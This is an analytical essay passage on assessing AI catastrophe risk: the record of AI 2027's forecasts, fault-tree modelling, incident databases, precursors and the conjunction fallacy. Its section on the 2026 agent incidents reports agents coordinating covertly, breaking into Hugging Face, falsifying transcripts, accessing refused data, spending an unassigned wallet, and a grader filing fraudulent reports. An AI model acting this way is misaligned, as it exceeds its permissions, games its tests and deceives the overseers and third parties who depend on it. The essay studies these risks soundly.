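The published graph of the forecast also contained an error. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared METR's measurements with the graph and found that real progress was at 0.66 times the predicted pace. Compared with a central trajectory of the model itself, the same measurements put progress at 1.04 times the predicted pace.

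The August 2026 update added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where a company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. This gives:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

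That puts the automation of coding in about May 2028, but the present uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey, which would move the date to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, 20 months later than an uplift of 4 would.

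Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people used their judgement to choose the inputs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that these people may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

The authors have moved their dates both later and earlier, with the later shift coming during 2025. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the original timeline forecast, Kokotajlo's median for an AI better than the best human programmers moved to 2029 and Lifland's to roughly 2032. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave the revised dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding, which is closer to Lifland's estimate than to Kokotajlo's, and 2034 for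 superintelligence.

In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. By April, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. That milestone is the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

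Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the story. Any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times would not have surprised METR, so the five-month figure is much less certain than it sounds.

### The record so far

*MIT Technology Review* published the newest scorecard on 9 December 2026, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises it. The scorecard finds *AI 2027* largely right about the revenue of leading AI companies, data centre spending, power use, and coding and hacking ability, but finds its social and economic forecasts much weaker. The table combines these findings with the *AI 2027* authors' own grading.

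| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| The leading company earns $35 billion in 2026 | Anthropic had nearly reached that figure by October |
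| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | The authors had seen no sign of it by August |
| The US stock market rises 30% in 2026 | It did not |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026 | No protest of that size took place |

Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions for 2025 was at about 65% of the forecast pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In their August 2026 update, they estimate 70–90%, depending on which metrics are used and how they are combined. They may be lenient in grading their own forecast, but Johannes Haus, an outside consultant who breaks the story into 66 testable hypotheses, made a similar estimate of about 70% until a few weeks before the December article.

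Counting successes works less well than measuring pace. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, published on LessWrong in April 2026, listed 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were "emerging" or not yet testable. Leaving those out would give a success rate of 27 out of 31 (87%), which is just as fair a figure to report.

Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) were among those who most underestimated it. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred, while AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. For most of this period, the forecast in *AI 2027* was also too fast,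 but it was right to take the prospect of rapid progress seriously.

The November evidence for even faster progress is limited. METR relied heavily on material from Anthropic, much of it redacted or based on staff estimates, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. But METR later struggled to find enough developers willing to work without AI, which suggests the tools had become much more useful.

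So far, events have tested only the opening of AI 2027. Correct predictions about revenue are not evidence that an AI system would plot against its makers, or that a takeover would succeed. The failed predictions are mostly about governments, markets and the public, and both endings depend on how governments behave. The premise of a close race has held up better than the account of Chinese policy. AI 2027 put DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain. In August, its authors cited an analysis that estimated the real gap at about four months, though they suspected it was wider.

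### From source to harm

Changing one event in a narrative means rewriting everything after it, whereas a pathway model is easy to adjust. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts to discuss how to build such a model for AI. They treat an AI system's capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. Harm also depends on how people use the system and whether the surrounding defences work.

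Two techniques from the 1975 reactor safety study are useful for building catastrophe scenarios. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first event and works forward, branching wherever a safeguard may succeed or fail. When joined, the two trees trace the whole path from the source of a hazard to the harm.

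Suppose the operator of a power grid serving 100 million people uses an AI system to forecast demand and decide which power stations run. The source of risk is the system's tendency to make serious errors in unusual weather. The outcome at the top of the fault tree is a blackout of the whole grid, which can happen in two ways.

- The AI produces a badly wrong schedule, the human operators miss the error, and the reserve power stations cannot make up the shortfall. All three failures must happen together, so an AND gate joins them.
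- A storm destroys major power lines, whatever the AI does. An OR gate joins this route to the other, because either is enough.

Each route is what engineers call a minimal cut set, meaning a combination of failures that causes the outcome but would not do so if any one of them were missing. With invented numbers, suppose that the AI makes a serious error in one year out of ten, that operators miss one such error in ten, and that the reserve fails one time in ten. The storm has an annual probability of 0.002. If all these events are independent:

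P(AI route) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

P(blackout) = 1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.003

The event tree starts from the blackout and follows what happens next.

| Power back within a day? | Backup generators hold? | Aid arrives in time? | Result | Probability, given a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | | | Economic losses | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | | Severe disruption | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| No | No | Yes | Many deaths | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.015 |
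| No | No | No | Catastrophe | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.005 |

The annual probability of catastrophe is 0.003 × 0.005, or 15 in a million. Without the AI route it would be 10 in a million, so the AI system adds 5. (This assumes that the human planners it replaced never made such errors, which is generous to them.)

Jackson and colleagues describe a similar method that Malcolm Murray and colleagues have developed for real cases. Murray's team estimates a baseline from historical data, then asks experts how an AI system's test results should change each number. The experts' answers become ranges, and a computer draws from them many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

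The event tree can also show how cumulative harms affect the risk of catastrophe. If years of disinformation have taught people to ignore official instructions, aid will fail more often. Raising the probability that aid fails from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the risk of catastrophe, even if a blackout is no more likely. Researchers would still have to measure how much distrust changes that probability.

### What pathway models cannot do yet

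The example assumed that the failures were independent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. Suppose the operators check the schedule with a second AI tool built on the same model, and planners use that model to decide how much reserve to keep. An error in the schedule would then raise the probability of each of the other failures to, say, 0.5. The probability of the AI route would rise from 0.001 to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the annual probability of catastrophe would rise from 15 to about 135 in a million.

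Modelling such links explicitly soon becomes difficult. Five quantities have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities have 45. Somebody has to estimate each correlation, usually from poor data, so a more detailed model may simply contain more guesses.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several imperfect models and checking whether they at least agree on which measures help most. The table illustrates this with the grid example, showing how much each of three possible repairs would reduce the annual probability of catastrophe, in chances per million.

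| Repair | If the failures are independent | If they are linked |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance that aid fails | 7.5 | 67 |
| Halve the chance of storm damage | 5 | 5 |
| Halve the chance that operators miss the error | 2.5 | 62 |

Better emergency aid comes first in both versions, so a government could choose it without knowing which version was right. Checking the AI's schedules moves from last place to a close second, which means that anyone deciding whether to pay for it must find out how closely the failures are linked. (A real decision would also have to consider what each repair costs.)

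Most models also describe one likely sequence of events against fixed defences, while defenders learn, attackers change tactics and AI systems improve within months. Bayesian networks represent links between variables better than simple trees do, but they cannot directly represent a loop in which an effect feeds back into its own cause. This seriously limits their use for the accumulative hypothesis, because Kasirzadeh's argument consists largely of such loops. Jackson and colleagues mention agent-based simulation, in which many simulated actors respond to one another, as a possible alternative. Their paper excludes job losses and algorithmic bias.

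No one can list every route to catastrophe, and some workshop participants thought many current estimates are effectively lower bounds. Adding a third cause of blackouts to the grid example could only raise the total. A lower bound can help a government compare safety measures, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release. The list of routes is incomplete even for cyberattacks, where researchers have detailed catalogues of attackers' methods. It is less complete for loss of control, which has no close historical parallel.

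The available data do not fit the models well either. Tests can show that an AI system has an ability, but they give little indication of how often someone will use it or how much damage would follow. Incident records often omit the part AI played. As more people use AI in their ordinary work, it will become harder, and perhaps impossible, to establish a baseline of what they could have done without it. Some researchers fill the gaps by asking language models to act as experts, which is circular when the question is how dangerous language models are.

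The hardest problem is validating the models. An insurer can check a flood risk model against records of past floods, but no AI catastrophe has happened, and the models are meant to help prevent one. Researchers can still check parts of a model by running trials of how much an AI system helps novices with one step of a scenario, or by varying each input to see which ones change the result. These checks can expose a bad model, but they can't show that the final probability is right.

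### Scenario scrutiny

A scenario can be useful even if nobody can put a reliable probability on it. The AI Futures Project has proposed "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out, concretely and in order, what would happen if someone adopted it. The test is whether the plan would still work given how the people carrying it out would be likely to behave. Relying on a major actor to behave against its own incentives counts against a plan, though its supporters may be able to explain why that actor would do so.

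The crisis in *AI 2027* is a good test of a rule that a company must stop using an AI model if its own researchers find that the model has deceived them. In the scenario, the researchers' evidence is frightening but open to dispute. The people who must decide would lose power by stopping, and a rival is only months behind, so they could easily conclude that the evidence did not count as deception. Outsiders learn of the problem only because somebody leaks it. This suggests that the rule needs an independent judge, a guaranteed way for the evidence to reach that judge, and the authority to enforce a decision.

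Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised two objections. The first was that political leaders often act on ego or impulse, so incentives are a poor guide to what they will do. The reply was that incentives are only a check on the plan, and that a good argument for expecting irrational behaviour could outweigh them. The second was that scenario writers assume, without saying so, who may decide, who can overrule whom and who will comply without enforcement. This is a fair warning, and writers can address it by stating those assumptions. In the example, a judge without the power to halt the model would not affect the outcome.

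A story in which a policy fails is usually more informative than one in which it succeeds, because the author controls what everybody does. A believable failure exposes a weakness that the policy's designers must address, but a policy may succeed only because the author made everyone cooperate. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* has this problem, as does *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and which Foster, in *Automating Humanity's Doom*, calls a blueprint for its best case. A fairer test would include some stories written by the plan's opponents.

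Testing the same policy in a different scenario also helps. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals that trail it by only one month. A company that obeyed the deception rule in this scenario could lose its lead within weeks, and its rivals might be running models with the same flaw. The rule would have to bind all three companies at once, and the judge would need access to evidence from each.

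## What the record of harm can show about catastrophe

The main reason to trust an assessment based on present harms is that the harms have happened. If a facial recognition system leads police to arrest the wrong man, a court can hear the evidence and a journalist can find him. Researchers can count similar cases and correct any errors in the record. Readers who doubt a scenario about an AI takeover in 2029 have no comparable evidence to check.

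This is a good argument for believing that the harms are real. It supports a conclusion about catastrophe only if a record of small harms is informative about very large ones, a premise people seldom state. The premise often holds in medicine. As *Dark Speculation* points out, a regulator considering a new drug already knows what liver damage looks like and roughly how much harm it does, so the regulator mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it. But medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that make such counting possible. Record-keeping for AI is only a few years old, and the worst outcomes may not resemble anything recorded so far.

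### The incident databases

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database for May to July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618. An earlier roundup by Atherton counted 108 for the three months to January. Of the 148, 27 concern scams and impersonation, 25 political manipulation, 19 errors in court filings and other formal records, and 18 robotaxis and other physical machines. Only 11 concern AI agents and cybersecurity.

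We cannot conclude that harm rose by 37%. Atherton, an editor of the database, warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. After reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched backwards through the local coverage. Kosovo has fewer than two million inhabitants, but 14 of the 25 political entries concern it. A similar search in another small country might turn up just as much. Other entries describe old events that the editors have only now reached, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

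Each entry also counts as one incident, however serious the event. One entry is for a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona. Another is for Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly underestimated the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

Rating the severity of each incident would help, but people find it hard to agree on the ratings. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately rated each of ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed their differences and agreed on every rating, so the record can be corrected, as its defenders claim. But ten incidents is a very small sample, and few entries will ever get that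 much attention from two experts.

The largest collection belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. By mid-September 2026 its monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, drawn from news reports around the world. The AI Incident Database has about one-eleventh as many entries, mostly because the two use different definitions and collection methods.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, says reported incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, based on the AI Incident Database. The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both could be true if journalists write more about AI every year. An aviation regulator can divide accidents by flights, but nobody knows how many times people used AI without incident, so nobody can calculate an accident rate for AI.

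The record's most serious gap for assessing catastrophic risk is events that don't reach the press. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies only 2% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database as happening before deployment, so the database contains very little about what happens inside AI companies during training and testing. Of 426 incidents of malicious use, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Victims complain about these incidents and journalists can report them, which is usually not the case when a model tries to deceive its testers.

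### Stretching a record

Even if the database recorded every incident and exactly how much harm each one caused, the chance of a catastrophe would be hard to work out.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about four years ago. If catastrophes arrived at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e^(−4λ), which stays above 5% until λ reaches about 0.75. At the usual 5% threshold, four years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out a rate of nearly three every four years. Hardly anyone believes the rate is that high, but their reasons don't come from this four-year record. The rate is also unlikely to be constant, because the AI systems of 2022 were far less capable than today's.

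The alternative is to extrapolate from small losses to large ones. In a hypothetical record of 1,600 incidents, 16, or 1%, cost more than $10 million. Losses above that level could follow either of two patterns.

| | A loss 10 times as large is 10 times rarer | A loss 10 times as large is 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of incidents above $100 million in the record | 1.6 | 0.16 |
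| Wait for a loss above $1 trillion, at 10,000 incidents a year | 1,000 years | 100 million years |

The two patterns give estimates of the likelihood of a trillion-dollar loss that differ by a factor of 100,000, yet it would be hard to tell from the record which pattern is true. Even if the more dangerous one were true, there would be a 20% chance of finding no incident above $100 million. Ninety-nine per cent of the entries, including all the small frauds and misquoted court cases, would have no bearing on which pattern is true.

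Both columns also assume that a catastrophe is an ordinary incident on a larger scale, with the same kinds of causes. Safety engineers have debated this for most of a century.

### The accident pyramid and Texas City

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, concluded from insurance and factory records in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Later writers drew this as a pyramid, and many managers took it to mean that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion. Heinrich's later editions limited the ratio to accidents of the same kind, but people who cited it often left out that condition.

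The safety consultant Fred Manuele, one of the best-known critics of the pyramid, could not find the original data. He also argued that many severe injuries have different causes from minor ones, so a campaign against cut fingers might not reduce them. But Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and reported in 2018 that less severe injuries did help to predict deaths. That makes sense where minor and fatal accidents are alike, or where the same careless management causes both. It is much less clear that a count of injuries can predict an explosion.

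BP's refinery in Texas City is the standard example of that difference. In 2004 it had the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the average for American refineries. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit pumped too much flammable liquid into a tower. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack, the vapour caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. In 2007 a panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the danger of fires and explosions at its refineries.

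However, other records contained plenty of warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the disaster, found eight serious releases from the same vent system between 1994 and 2004. Six of them formed clouds of flammable vapour at or near ground level, any of which could have exploded if ignited. Nobody would have found these precursors by counting minor injuries.

Texas City therefore counts against using injury rates to assess the risk of an explosion, but supports using small incidents such as vapour releases. Vapour releases are part of the causal chain that ends in an explosion, while slips and falls are not. One refinery cannot show how reliable such warnings are. Investigators looked for earlier releases because they knew an explosion had followed, and other refineries may have had similar releases for decades without a disaster.

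The same distinction applies to AI. A government could halve voice-cloning fraud through better checks at banks and learn nothing about whether AI companies can control their most capable models. A rise in fraud would be equally poor evidence that an AI takeover was close, even if it contributed gradually to a catastrophe, as the accumulative hypothesis describes.

### The Lucretius problem

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about rare events, uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. The name comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who remarked that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a bigger one. In *Dark Speculation*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors use a model from insurance to try to work out the consequences of this habit.

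The model divides possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a new scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and if the event then happens, it moves to the observed group. Events never move back, on the assumption that nobody forgets a scenario.

Each kind of catastrophe has a yearly rate, λ, and a mean loss, ξ, so its expected loss is λξ a year. Analysts who never write scenarios will still notice some of the imagined catastrophes, perhaps from the news or a novel. If they notice a share π, then their estimate is too low by:

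(1 − π)λξ

Suppose that an imagined catastrophe would happen once a century on average (λ = 0.01) and cost $500 billion, and that the analyst notices a fifth of the risk (π = 0.2). The expected loss is $5 billion a year, and the analyst allows for only $1 billion of it:

(1 − 0.2) × 0.01 × $500 billion = $4 billion a year

The actual loss would be zero in about 99 years out of 100, so experience would rarely give the analyst reason to doubt the estimate.

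The scenario writer can make mistakes too. Someone who believes that the catastrophe will happen once a decade, when the right figure is once a century, overstates the expected loss by:

(0.1 − 0.01) × $500 billion = $45 billion a year

That is more than ten times the other analyst's error. In this example, a scenario writer whose estimated rate was more than 1.8 times too high would do worse than the analyst who neglected most of the risk, and no one can estimate the rate of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. The comparison is a little harsh on the scenario writer, because it treats a dollar of overestimate as just as bad as a dollar of underestimate. Guessing too high may be better if a cheap precaution would prevent a $500 billion loss, but an overestimate could be the more expensive mistake if it leads a government to ban a useful technology.

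*Dark Speculation* does consider this danger. It describes a "red line event", whose expected loss is so large that a regulator would prohibit or delay the use of AI, and admits that an overanxious estimate could wrongly trigger such a decision. It proposes that one group write the scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. Underwriters who did not invent a scenario should find it easier to give it a probability near zero. The mathematics, however, assumes that they correct the estimated rate more strongly as the scenario becomes more extreme. That may be true of experienced insurers, but they learned their scepticism from claims on events that do happen, and there have been no claims from AI catastrophes.

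### What insurers already do

The United States already runs an exercise of roughly this kind. The Treasury, which administers a federal terrorism insurance programme, sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack on a real city that specifies the location, time and area affected. Each insurer estimates what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The attack need not resemble any past event, so the exercise avoids the Lucretius problem.

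The details matter because an insurer that knows exactly which streets an attack would affect can look up which buildings and employers it covers there. It could not do this with a prompt as vague as "a terrorist attack in a large city." *Dark Speculation* proposes using detailed scenarios in the same way for AI, over repeated rounds with new scenarios in each.

But the Treasury mainly asks for the loss if the attack happens, and does not ask how likely the attack is. The exercise is therefore a good precedent for estimating ξ but a poor one for λ, which was the source of the entire tenfold error in the example. An AI version would also have to cover catastrophes that spread across borders, whereas the attacks in the insurance exercise are mostly local and brief.

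### What the model leaves out

The expression (1 − π)λξ measures how far the analyst's estimate is from the scenario-based estimate, not how far it is from the true risk. *Dark Speculation* assumes that an analyst without scenarios cannot estimate the imagined risks better than the people who write the scenarios, so more speculation always looks like an improvement. If the scenarios are far-fetched, an analyst who ignores four-fifths of them may be closer to the true risk than one who considers them all. The model shows how much speculation changes the estimate, but outside evidence is needed to show that the change is an improvement.

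The model divides losses into a gradual part and sudden jumps, and the procedure estimates only the jumps, which excludes slow-moving risk by assumption. This is convenient for an insurer, but a steady loss of resilience or human influence would never appear in the estimate, however long the exercise continued. The Lucretius problem could also apply to gradual decline, since people may assume that institutions will recover because they always have.

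The model also adds up risks as if they did not interact. The paper concedes that this is unrealistic, because a damaged power grid would disrupt financial markets and one newly discovered weakness could set off a series of attacks. It argues that speculation would still improve the estimates. That is plausible, but the sums could be badly wrong. If a grid failure and a financial crash would each cost $500 billion alone but $3 trillion together, because nobody could pay for repairs, separate estimates would miss the extra $2 trillion.

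However many scenarios people write, some possible catastrophes will remain unimagined. The paper notes that people who have spent years writing scenarios might underestimate what they have missed, while someone who has written none might correctly assume that a great deal is missing. It also raises a problem specific to AI. A system with the goal of causing harm could favour methods that nobody had prepared for, so publishing every scenario might steer it towards methods the scenarios leave out. The paper suggests keeping some scenarios private, although other researchers could not then check them. People may also misjudge the published scenarios, since a vivid story may seem more likely than it is.

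### What counts as a precursor

Precursors are real events that matter because of a possible disaster, so they offer a way to use both kinds of evidence. Deciding which events qualify is difficult because almost any malfunction shares something with some imaginable catastrophe.

American nuclear regulators have a workable rule for identifying precursors to reactor core damage. When something goes wrong at a power station, they use fault trees and event trees to calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already failed. The event counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million.

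The earlier power grid example shows how the rule would work for AI. Suppose that the AI system produces a badly wrong schedule and the human operators catch it. Nobody is hurt, no journalist hears of it, and no database gains an entry. But the operators would have missed the error one time in ten, the reserve would have failed one time in ten, and a blackout had a 0.005 chance of becoming a catastrophe:

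0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005, or 50 in a million

If the failures are linked, so that operators and reserve each fail half the time after such an error, the figure is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.00125, or 1,250 in a million

The same harmless event is 25 times as alarming in the second case, and people can't tell from the event alone which case is right. To judge how serious a precursor is, they need a scenario of what could have followed, which limits the claim that present harms can be assessed without speculation.

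The nearest category in the AI databases is the OECD's "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, though nobody has reported any. One OECD entry, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), concerns hidden instructions that could hijack AI web browsers. The category usefully separates near misses from actual harms, but "plausibly" is a weak standard, and the harm could be anything from a stolen password to a disaster.

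### The agent incidents of 2026

The most serious possible precursors of catastrophe so far come from OpenAI's own tests. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the episode from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to cheat, found one another, and began to divide the work.

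The table compares what they did with the steps of a typical takeover scenario.

| Step in a takeover | What METR found |
|---|---|
| AI systems coordinate without permission | About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated used a shared message board |
| They break through security | About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face |
| They conceal their actions | They looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained small falsifications |
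| They pursue a lasting goal of their own | Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored |
| They keep control when people try to stop them | No sign of this in the period studied, and activity fell after many runs ended on 12 July |

The first three rows are stronger evidence than GPT-4's isolated deceptions in 2023. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Agents also joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assignment. Given this episode, a scenario writer no longer needs to argue that AI agents could coordinate against their instructions.

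The last two rows distinguish a takeover from a serious security breach, and evidence for them is missing. An agent pursuing a good score has no obvious reason to govern a country. The July incident does not show agents seizing resources on anything like the scale of the paperclip story, although a system with a modest goal might still do so. The incident is a much closer precursor to a large cyberattack that begins as a badly contained test. Such an attack would need fewer further steps than a takeover, and it could be catastrophic if the target were a hospital network or a power grid instead of a website for AI developers.

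METR's findings have limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI, and they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reports that, except where it says otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

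Incident databases tend to miss this kind of event. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. The public heard about the incident because the agents attacked another company. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, it might have remained private.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. Staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. The alert resembles the vapour releases at Texas City, though the resemblance is easier to see now than it was in June. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents presumably gets many alerts,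 and outsiders cannot tell how bad the decision was without knowing how many of them led to nothing.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June but that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access, after repeatedly questioning whether this was ethical. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used the money to finish its task. Neither incident caused catastrophic damage, but in both, the model considered whether it had permission and then dismissed its own objection.

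The 19 cases are an unreliable starting point for a trend line, because OpenAI extended its monitoring after the summer and may find more incidents even if its models behave better. The selection of companies is also narrow. Of the 24 publicly sourced cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 come from Anthropic's documents and three from OpenAI's. A company that published nothing would appear to have no incidents. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI acknowledges that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Disclosure is largely voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events.

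Knowing what caused the cases would be more useful than knowing how many there were. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, including what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already recommended what incident reports should contain and what information companies should keep for investigators. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that the Hugging Face attack may have happened because automated graders rewarded successful cheating in earlier training. If so, any model trained in a similar way could have the same fault, and fixing one test would not remove it.

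The published cases give some evidence that the graders are a weak point. In the hospital data case, the AI model that graded the task did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some responses as correct. In the most recent case, from 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. If graders share the weaknesses of the models they check, as the second AI tool does in the grid example, each near miss is more serious. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and blocked live internet access during training and testing. To score the 19 cases as nuclear regulators score theirs, an investigator would need to know how often the new defences fail, both separately and together.

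## Whether detailed scenarios deserve belief

Judging how close the agent incidents of 2026 came to catastrophe requires a story about what could have happened next. Adding detail to such a story often makes it more believable but less likely to be true.

### The conjunction rule

According to the conjunction rule of probability, two things cannot both happen more often than either of them happens:

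P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Adding a detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable. For example, every day when it rains and the trains run late is also a day when the trains run late. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people readily break this rule when the extra detail fits the picture they already have in mind. They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

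Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment concerns an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about social justice and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was also active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

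The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked another 119 people to rate the probability of each statement on a scale from 1 to 9, and 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When the plainer option said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% still made the mistake, so wording explains only part of the effect.

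Money and training also reduce the error. It fell to 56% when people chose which statement they would bet on, and to 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) found significantly fewer mistakes when they offered mild incentives. People can avoid the fallacy if they have a reason to look for it, but a reader absorbed in a good story may not have one.

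Professional forecasters make the same kind of error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although both events happening was necessarily less likely than the suspension alone.

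Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't establish which was wrong. The Polish story may have led the second group to give too high a figure. Or the first group may have given too low a figure because they hadn't thought of Poland, in which case the story reminded the others of a real route to a crisis. Tversky and Kahneman's conclusion allows for both. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but warn that using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities can be highly misleading.

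### One story and its family

Suppose a catastrophe scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, there is an 89% chance that at least one will turn out false. A reader can therefore be right that every step is likely even though the story as a whole is probably false. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps.

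However, someone deciding whether to worry about AI does not need any particular story to come true. Suppose there are fifteen routes to catastrophe, that only one of them can happen, and that each has a 1% chance:

15 × 0.01 = 0.15

A critic could take the fifteen stories one at a time and correctly call each of them very improbable. There would still be a 15% chance of catastrophe. (If the routes were independent, so that more than one could happen, the figure would be 14%.)

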